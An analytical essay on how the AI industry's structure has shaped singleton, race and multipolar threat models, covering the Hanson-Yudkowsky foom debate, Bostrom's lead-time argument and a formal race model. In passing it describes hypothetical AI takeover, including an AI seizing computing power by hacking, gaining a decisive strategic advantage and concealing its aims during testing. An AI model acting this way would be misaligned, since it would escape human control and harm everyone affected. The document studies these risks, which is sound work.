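# How the Structure of the AI Industry Has Shaped Which AI Threat Models Researchers Find Plausible

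## Three kinds of AI threat model and how an industry's structure is measured

Researchers who study AI risk ask, among other things, how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They have emphasized different dangers at different times. Around 2008 the best-known writing dealt with a single system or group that takes control of everything. Later authors gave more attention to developers who race one another and neglect safety, and to harm that arises among many powerful actors with nobody in charge. Over the same years, the AI industry went from having no serious laboratories to having one feared leader, then to a commercial race, and by 2026 to a small leading group with many followers close behind.

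Researchers may have changed their minds about the danger because they learned something, or because the industry around them looked different. The market's influence on their thinking is only a hypothesis, and the match between their views and the industry's structure could be a coincidence. Where the market did influence researchers, they may have been right to let it, since the present state of an industry is some evidence about its future. The more serious suspicion is anchoring, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments, in which a starting point pulls an estimate further than its value as evidence warrants.

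### The singleton, race and multipolar families

A threat model describes how AI could cause catastrophe, including who or what acts, by what steps, and under what conditions. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides it into a development model, which explains how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Shah's example of a development model is a technical one, training by gradient descent (the standard way of fitting a network to data). But the number of developers, and how far apart they are, can matter just as much to what happens next.

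Some researchers argue for the picture of the future behind their threat model, while others simply assume it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) assumes without argument that the surroundings of AI will resemble today's in important respects: many governments and companies share power, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. The paper's conclusions hold only if these assumptions do. This is a legitimate approach, and Bales states the assumptions openly, but it shows one way the present market can shape a picture of the future. This influence is harder to spot when authors don't state the same assumptions.

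**Singleton.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The definition is hard to meet. On Bales's account, the world has always been multipolar, even in the years after the Cold War when the United States had no equal, because other countries and corporations could still check it.

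In a singleton threat model, the agency at the top is bad. Suppose a laboratory uses its best model to design the next one, which designs another in turn (recursive self-improvement). After a month, the newest system can break into every rival's computers and stop their work. The laboratory now has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whoever controls the system then rules the world, or the system itself does if nobody controls it.

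In a **race** threat model, rivals cut back on safety in order to be first. Suppose two companies each plan six months of tests for a new model. In the second month, one hears that the other will launch in spring and shortens its remaining tests to three weeks. It therefore skips the test planned for month five, which would have caught the model concealing its aims. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) file this danger under "competitive dynamics" in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of published lists of AI risks, and include races between states as well as companies.

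In a **multipolar** threat model, many AI systems or their owners hold power, and the harm comes from how they interact. Suppose thousands of companies, none of them careless, hand their purchasing, hiring and lobbying to AI agents that do just what their owners ask. Companies that keep people in those jobs lose customers to companies that don't. Twenty years later, workers have no leverage because nobody needs anything they could withhold, though nobody chose this outcome. On a much smaller scale, Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment that mixed driving models trained on American customs for yielding to emergency vehicles with models trained on Indian ones. The models blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing a path.

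The families overlap, partly because a race is a process, while "singleton" and "multipolar" describe how power ends up distributed. A race can end with one winner in control or with a lasting balance of power.

The essay *Paths to singleton* suggests that what might decide between the two is largely commercial. If developers earn most by selling each advance as soon as they have it, anyone with capital can buy access, and the balance tends to hold. If they earn more by keeping advances to themselves and using them for further research, the leader may eventually gain a permanent lead. Leaks push back towards balance, and so does renting out models, because rivals can use a company's best model to catch up even if its methods stay secret.

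Fear of one outcome can also help cause another. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that calls for more work on decentralised futures, points out that several states already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. They might strike first if they came to believe that one AI project was about to take over the world. The post also treats "unipolar" and "multipolar" as the ends of a spectrum, with a handful of nationalised AI projects somewhere in the middle. Much of the recent worry about concentrated power is also about outcomes in the middle of that spectrum.

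Bostrom's paper contained early versions of all three families. It listed arms races, evolutionary pressure towards dystopia in a world of many independent agents, and a small group that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against everyone else. Bostrom presented a good singleton as a possible solution to all of these, but warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, citing mainly the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. The state of the AI industry played no part in that argument, so whatever later authors learned from the market, they did not need it to think of these dangers.

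### Measuring the industry

"One company dominates" and "the field is crowded" can both be true of an industry at the same time, because such phrases can refer to any of four different measures.

The simplest measure is a count of frontier developers, the organisations whose best model is at or near the highest capability of its time. The count depends heavily on how "near" is defined. There may be three frontier developers if their models can lag the leading one by up to three months, and ten if they can lag by up to a year.

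Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, so it doesn't require a cut-off. It is most directly relevant to the singleton family, and Bostrom later built an argument on it. Lead time is hard to observe because a developer may hold back its best model, and outsiders can compare only the released ones.

A developer's share of computing power indicates what it could do next, since training and running large models takes enormous numbers of chips. Ownership can be a misleading measure of that share, because a company may rent most of its data centre to a competitor.

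Share of sales is the measure that economists usually reach for, and they usually condense it into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Ten equal firms give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 for the four-firm market. Squaring gives the largest firms most of the weight, so the firm with 40% contributes more than half of the 3,000. If the two smallest firms merge, the index rises to 3,400, even though the largest firm is no further ahead of any rival.

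The index can be calculated for computing power as well as for sales, but not for capability, which has no total to divide into percentages. Market concentration in sales can be completely different from the size of the leading developer's advantage in capability. Suppose there are four developers whose best models are within two months of one another. One of them also makes the office software that most businesses use, and it takes 70% of sales while the others get 10% each. The index is 5,200, which looks close to monopoly, yet any of the four could have the best model within a few months. Now suppose there are ten developers with equal sales, which gives an index of 1,000. One of them has an unreleased model a year ahead of anything on the market and is using it to build the next. This industry is more competitive by sales, but a singleton is easier to imagine in it.

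Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, further weaken the link between who earns revenue and who has a capability, because thousands of people can gain the capability without a sale. For a multipolar scenario, that spread may matter more than who earns the revenue.

### Salience and credence

Salience is how much attention a scenario gets in writing and research, while credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A scenario can get more attention without anyone thinking it more likely. If a market boom leads ten people to write about AI races, salience has gone up, but we can't tell from the publications alone whether those ten people, or their readers, now think a catastrophic race is more probable.

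The best direct evidence on the difference comes from a survey conducted in August 2020. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all "other"; 75 replied. The five scenarios were chosen because they were the most prominent in earlier discussion, but prominence was a poor guide to what the respondents believed. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other" was 20%, and most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. Individual respondents disagreed sharply even though the medians for the five scenarios were similar, and they rated their own confidence low, at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

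In the same survey, 69% said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their probability for the scenario of a fast, single takeover named after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The survey paper points out that respondents may still find the scenario's premises as plausible as ever, but have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

A larger study from late 2025 shows a similar gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected anonymous estimates from 272 experts over three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% from competitive dynamics and 18.0% from the centralisation of power, if governments and companies carry on as they are. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, and "catastrophic" starts at a million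 deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score of all 24 risks. Yet when the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five, while power centralisation came second. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain such mismatches, because experts scored severity only in areas they knew but chose their top concerns from the full list. The experts may also have cared about things the severity scale left out.

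### Testing the hypothesis

The test consists of four questions about each of seven moments between 2008 and 2026: what the industry looked like at the time, by the measures above; which scenario researchers put forward; what reasons they gave; and what happened next.

The third question matters most. An argument based on how learning algorithms behave, or on the logic of competition in general, still applies when the market changes. One based on the current number of leading laboratories applies only while that number holds, so it needs a reason to expect the number to last. The fourth question is a check on the others, since the market sometimes changed within a year or two of being confidently described. It cannot settle them, because whether a forecast came true doesn't establish how well it was reasoned.

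The record consists mostly of prominent texts picked out with hindsight, and a text often becomes prominent because it suited its moment. Someone who worried about many competing AIs in a year when others feared a single company may have found no readers. This selection is a serious weakness in the record because it would make the fit between market and threat model look closer than it was. Readers also select within a single book. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* notes that *Superintelligence* describes many scenarios but that most people seem to remember only one.

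The two most relevant systematic counts do not track the three families of threat model over time. Slattery and colleagues coded 74 published frameworks of AI risk in the 2026 edition of their database. Only 7% mentioned risks from interaction among AI agents, the closest category to a multipolar scenario. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation each appeared in more than a fifth but no more than half of the frameworks. This gives some support to the complaint in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that forecasters neglect decentralised futures. But 93% of the documents date from after 2020, so the count is of little use for the earlier half of the period. It also excluded documents devoted to a single category of risk, which include many of the best-known texts on takeover or racing.

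The other count does cover change over time, from 2020 to 2025, but it sorts papers by technical topic. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers to 0.6%, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from a combined 18% to 60%. The paper links the shift to the spread of large language models and chat products, so researchers seem to have followed the industry, at least in what they studied. Their fears may not have changed, since a researcher who moved from proving theorems about ideal agents to looking for faults in chatbots could have been worried about the same catastrophe throughout.

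## 2008: the singleton argument before there was an AI industry

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second debate, held live in 2011.

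Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that few events in history would compare with it, and that somebody should already be working on making it safe. They differed most over the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

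### AI development in 2008

No company in 2008 sold general AI or anything close to it. Technology companies used machine learning in search engines and spam filters, and university groups published work on narrow problems. DeepMind and OpenAI were founded later, in 2010 and 2015. The few people who wanted to build a general system favored very different approaches. Some were entering common-sense facts into a program called Cyc, while others hoped to evolve an intelligence or copy the brain. According to Hanson, most older AI researchers thought success was many decades off.

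Yudkowsky worked for one of the small groups, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit founded in 2000 whose donors included the investor Peter Thiel. The institute hoped for a "Friendly AI" that would keep its values however many times it rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky said openly that he did not yet know how to build one. When people said they wouldn't support an institute that wrote no software, it took up a project called OpenCog, which by his account did not make the institute more credible.

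None of the four measures of industry structure is meaningful for 2008. General AI did not exist, so there was no frontier, no developer had a lead, and there were no sales from which to calculate a concentration index. Some companies owned far more computers than others, but nobody knew how to use them to build general intelligence.

### How one project could outgrow the world

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a small team that adds a few deep discoveries of its own to what other researchers have published. In the 2011 debate he guessed that about ten major insights were missing, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. He based this guess on the brain, which is powerful but built from a fairly short set of genetic instructions, about 30,000 genes for the whole body.

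The team's system then starts to improve its own ability to improve. Until now, Yudkowsky argued, whatever did the improving had stayed nearly the same while its products got better. Evolution built brains without becoming much cleverer itself, and people built computers without redesigning their own heads. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared the change to reinvesting the returns on a bond. A constant investment returns a constant amount each year, so the total after t years is

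y = mt.

If the investor puts the returns back in, growth depends on how much is already there:

dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt), starting from 1.

With m at 0.1 per year, fifty years gives 5 units the first way and about 148 the second.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to go faster still, because technology was already growing exponentially with unimproved human brains doing the research. Suppose computing power doubles in eighteen months, computers do the research, and each doubling also doubles their research speed. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky did not take such curves literally, since real progress would meet bottlenecks and physical limits. He concluded only that the process would either fizzle out or explode, because a takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing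 returns of exactly the right strength.

A reader commented under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow from fast, which is a good objection. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that the speeds people would experience as gradual are a small part of the possible range. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how likely different speeds are, and he had no measurement of m to support it.

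Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from human evolution. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large as those of a typical primate of their size, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. This suggests that natural selection did not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He said the evidence only lightly suggested that general intelligence has a sharp threshold, because the two lineages had been apart long enough for many complex changes. He was more confident that an AI could grow faster than a brain. Our ancestors took about five million years to enlarge their brains fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

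Extra hardware could also speed up an AI that was improving too slowly. *Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It gets more computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet, or by renting it. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes the AI only ten times as fast, it needs five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the larger system. Yudkowsky expected the real intelligence explosion to begin once the AI could do AI theory as well as its makers.

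For one AI to win, its gains also have to stay with it. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky argued that they would, because different AI systems store knowledge in incompatible forms. Programmers could obtain raw data or a published algorithm, but could not buy what someone else's AI had learned and add it to their own. The leading system would therefore increase its lead over its rivals, and unless its makers had worked out how to give it good values, it would use its power for ends that no human wanted.

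### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson also expected change to be very fast. He saw economic history as a series of growth modes, with humans, farming and industry each bringing a large acceleration, and he thought the next one might shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. But he doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself.

First movers seemed to have gained a smaller advantage with each of the earlier transitions. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking territory, and the other half from neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but Edinburgh, where Hanson thought it began, did not take over the world. He attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily as people came to share more standards.

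Hanson used the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example of tools that improve tools. Engelbart set out in 1962 to build software that would make his own team better at building software, and in 1968 he showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a team take over an economy, Engelbart's team was a promising candidate. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

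He put the same point in numbers. Twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought a takeover would take more than twenty orders of magnitude (over sixty doublings), because the AI would start out weaker than one person and finish stronger than the whole world. Yudkowsky replied that the project might spend years reaching the critical point, and would then need only two to six orders of magnitude (about seven to twenty doublings) to reach molecular nanotechnology, which would provide the rest of the increase. Whether twenty such insights would be enough therefore depends on where the count starts and whether nanotechnology does what Yudkowsky expected.

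Behind this was a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the mind's basic design. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge stock of particular knowledge and habits a mind accumulates. In 2011 he argued by analogy that a better-planned city in the desert would not draw people away from New York, because New York already has so much in it. The argument predated the debate. In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list exchange, Hanson had pointed out that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with one another, yet most innovation comes from ideas shared between people. An AI's advantage at sharing ideas internally would have to be enormous to outweigh that.

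Hanson's favoured route to machine intelligence, whole-brain emulation, fitted this view. It means scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. He expected it to succeed in two to six decades, probably before hand-coded AI. An emulation would begin with everything the scanned person knew.

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Hanson's models assumed a future of agents much like humans, only cheaper, and left out what would happen if somebody made the agents themselves faster or smarter. He argued that trends produced by human brains might not continue once something else did the thinking. Hanson answered that economists routinely model improvements to products, and that parts of minds could be products too.

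### Did the field suggest the scenario?

There was no AI market in 2008, so market concentration cannot explain why Yudkowsky feared a singleton then. He credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had proposed it in the 1960s.

A more plausible suggestion is that a field of tiny projects made a lone inventor easy to imagine. There is direct evidence for this in the 2011 debate, where Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", and said he pictured a team much like the would-be AI teams "you see nowadays". He was on such a team himself. Hanson remarked that the scenario was flattering to aspiring Einsteins.

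The state of the field was part of the argument as well as the imagery. Yudkowsky repeatedly supported his case for locality by pointing to the AI of the time, in which designs were incompatible and there was no trade in learned knowledge. He allowed that this might change, but said that anyone who expected it to would have to make the case. This comes close to anchoring, because AI in 2008 was a young field that had produced nothing like the systems under discussion, so its practices were weak evidence about the period in which such systems would exist.

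Hanson made roughly this reply in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge on a few standards, and that commercial software firms work much harder than academics or visionaries to make their products compatible. He was also extrapolating from an existing industry, but a mature one. His view has held up better on this point. Developers now share standard tools and designs, and they can build on what an open-weight model has learned, although the leading companies keep their best models proprietary.

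The rest of Yudkowsky's case does not depend on tiny projects. The recursion argument and the comparison with chimpanzees would apply equally to an AI in a large company. He also thought a world where AIs traded improvements and advanced together would still be fatal by default. Humans in that economy would be like a country that nobody could invest in and that could adopt none of the new technology. Yudkowsky reached this multipolar scenario by dropping the assumption about incompatible designs. Hanson thought AIs would preserve the legal institutions that protect humans, because they would need those institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

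Hanson was looking at the same field of small, scattered projects, and he gave the idea of a lone inventor less than one chance in a hundred. If such projects had been enough to make the idea seem likely, they should have had some of that effect on him. The debaters' training seems to explain the difference better. Yudkowsky described Hanson's outlook as having "a distinctly economic zeitgeist" and admitted that he himself seldom thought about more than one mind at a time. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on the condition that superintelligence came at all, and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Two debaters and a blogger are a small sample. Still, the tiny projects probably influenced Yudkowsky's view of who would build the AI more than they influenced his belief that it would be dangerous.

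### What became of the neural networks

Yudkowsky and Hanson both dismissed something close to the method that later worked. Yudkowsky mocked people who proposed to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain, and run the best available neural networks on it. He granted that copying the brain or evolving an intelligence would eventually succeed, given enough resources, but did not say the same of the supercomputer plan. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture.

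Today's leading models are neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of data, much of it human writing. Training them costs more than any basement team could afford. The dependence on human writing fits Hanson's claim that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. But the models get that knowledge through general learning methods, as Yudkowsky expected, rather than from hand-entered facts like those in Cyc, a project Hanson admired.

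Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's version of the gradual view, with its forecast about emulation, less relevant than it was. But his objection to a local explosion does not depend on emulation, and he has kept it. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) that Luke Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson compared the scenario to a comic-book super-villain plot and wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. In 2019 he added a comparison with large firms.

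Yudkowsky now accepts that huge networks can become very capable without anyone understanding them, but he does not think this is a safe way to build AI. He objected in 2008 partly because people who don't know how their AI works cannot predict what it will do, and he has said the same of modern systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would kill everyone.

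## 2013 to 2014: Bostrom's lead-time argument and the first race model

Yudkowsky's case for a single winner had depended on AI projects being largely unable to use one another's discoveries. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that a single winner could emerge even if rivals copied the leader, provided that they copied more slowly than the leader advanced. The outcome would then depend on how the leader's lead time compared with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

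Bostrom argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to take off will almost certainly finish before any other starts, and will then have a decisive strategic advantage. If a takeoff lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. He thought a takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

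### How long leaders have stayed ahead

Bostrom estimated a typical lead from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country followed the first by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellite launch, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with the intercontinental missile, and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. Such lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

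Six cases from one rivalry are a thin basis for a forecast, and the lags depend on which milestone one counts. Bostrom's table dates the American intercontinental missile to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960. But the Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Cold War history, and the first American success came in 1958. Counting by successful tests puts the Soviet Union ahead. People at the time also misjudged leads. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, recounts how American scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

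Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy to AI, but their lags are hard to measure because developers release software in instalments and competing products do different things. In his example from mathematics, British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.

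Bostrom expected better surveillance and a more connected world to shorten lags, but he thought that even a rival that could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to the leader's approach. A participant in an online reading group on the book doubted this, arguing that a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that a leader and a follower move along the same path, L months apart, and that capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

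2^(L/D).

If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2⁶, or 64, times as capable.

Bostrom expected the doubling time to shrink during the takeoff. The turning point, which he called the crossover, comes when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined. He described a one-year takeoff in which a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader can disable the follower before the follower's growth speeds up.

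One of the book's simple growth models makes it possible to calculate how such a gap widens. At first, outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every eighteen months. After the crossover the AI's own effort, which grows with its capability, becomes the larger part:

dI/dt = (c + I)I,

where I is capability and c is the constant effort from outside. The curve goes to infinity eighteen months after the crossover, although Bostrom expected physical limits to intervene. Now put a follower on the same curve, six months behind. The leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower at its own crossover and 2.3 times as capable a year later. Just before the eighteen months are up, when the leader has improved a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable. The calculation leaves out anything the follower might learn from the leader.

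Bostrom gave two reasons why the follower might learn less than usual from the leader. A project that falls far enough behind may lack the tools that the leader's newest methods depend on, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. An AI that runs its own research would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

Even a factor of 64 or 260 may not be enough to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, who became a prominent alignment researcher, raised this objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one of the reading group's weekly summaries. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in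 productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over thirteen doublings, so the team would need a lead of about thirteen years if its productivity doubled every year, which is far outside Bostrom's historical range, or about thirteen months if it doubled every month, which is well inside it.

Another participant replied that a project could win with much less, by overpowering the world's armies or by stealing. Christiano thought that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team weaker than the world's militaries, and that others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. They disagreed about how likely such a jump was, which had little to do with the number of AI companies in 2014. In *Soft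 takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to extend the argument to slow takeoffs.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom listed several reasons why human groups hold back, including that states seldom stake everything they have on a gamble, and that people who seize power together have to worry that a smaller group among them will push the others out. He thought these reasons might apply much less to a unified AI.

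### Multipolar outcomes in the same book

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes is twice as long as the one on decisive strategic advantage, although much of the rest of the book is about controlling one superintelligence. *Superintelligence 17*, a later summary from the reading group, warned readers not to mistake the book's emphasis for a consensus and named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the opposite view.

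The chapter starts by comparing human workers to horses. In a world with cheap digital substitutes for people, secure property rights and little regulation, wages fall to roughly what a substitute costs, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, who become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

The digital population then grows, because software can reproduce far faster than people can. If each new mind receives a share of a common pool, numbers will increase until resources run short. Requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources would avoid this. Later parts of the chapter discuss whether efficient digital workers would enjoy their lives or be conscious at all, and how a singleton might still form afterwards, for example by treaty or through a second technological transition.

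This scenario does not require anyone to win anything. Like Hanson, Bostrom used the economics of wages and population to construct it, and he needed no examples from the AI industry.

### Teams that cut safety in order to win

*Superintelligence* also has a short section on races, with a box based on a model from the previous year. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first AI.

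In their model, each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

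A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, µ, is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε.

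- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

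If µ is at least as large as en, all teams take full precautions. When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

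| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

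Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a strong rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Teams that don't know their own capabilities or their rivals' have neither reason. Full information can still be safer than partial information when enmity is low, as the last two rows of the table show.

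The paper recommended building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. Its advice on information was less definite, because secrecy helps in some cases but can also make trust harder to build. Bostrom came back to this problem in a later paper on openness.

These percentages vary widely with the values chosen for µ and e, which nobody has measured for a real contest, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, so it leaves out disasters caused by a team's overoptimism. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in a journal, they added to the abstract the condition that its lessons apply if the results persist in more realistic models.

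### If the first AI does not settle everything

Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assumed that the first AI would be very powerful and transformative. In their model, the race ends as soon as one team builds it. Most technologies have not worked like this. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity.

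Without the assumption, a company that comes second loses less. If it can still sell a similar product six months later, it has less reason to take risks. In the model, this would be like lowering e. With two teams that know neither their own skill nor each other's, halving e removes the danger.

However, the losers' precautions would start to matter. Suppose both teams in the first example release an AI, each with an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 75%, compared with 50% when only the winner's AI counts. The extra danger comes from the number of risky systems in use, so it would remain even if the teams stopped racing.

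Teams could also respond to each other over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide when to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. RAND has modelled when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting one, which Armstrong and colleagues took as given. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in technology quality, intensity of deployment, and hardware.

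A first AI that determines the whole outcome has a decisive strategic advantage. So in 2013 and 2014 the race scenario complemented the singleton scenario rather than competing with it. It described how people might behave on the way to a singleton, and why the winner's AI might be unsafe.

### A race model before there was a race

When Armstrong and colleagues published their report in October 2013, there was no commercial race to build general AI. The most prominent company with that aim was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in London in 2010. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave the reported price as $400 million to $500 million. Facebook had also been interested, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014),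 a notice from USI, the Swiss university where Legg took a doctorate.

Kopytoff (2014) reported in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* that DeepMind had about 50 employees and no commercial product. Its researchers had recently described a program that taught itself to play seven Atari games. The "arms race" in the headline was between Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, and Google stood to gain better search results, more relevant advertisements, photo tagging and voice recognition. As in 2008, nobody could have measured a lead in general AI or a share of its sales.

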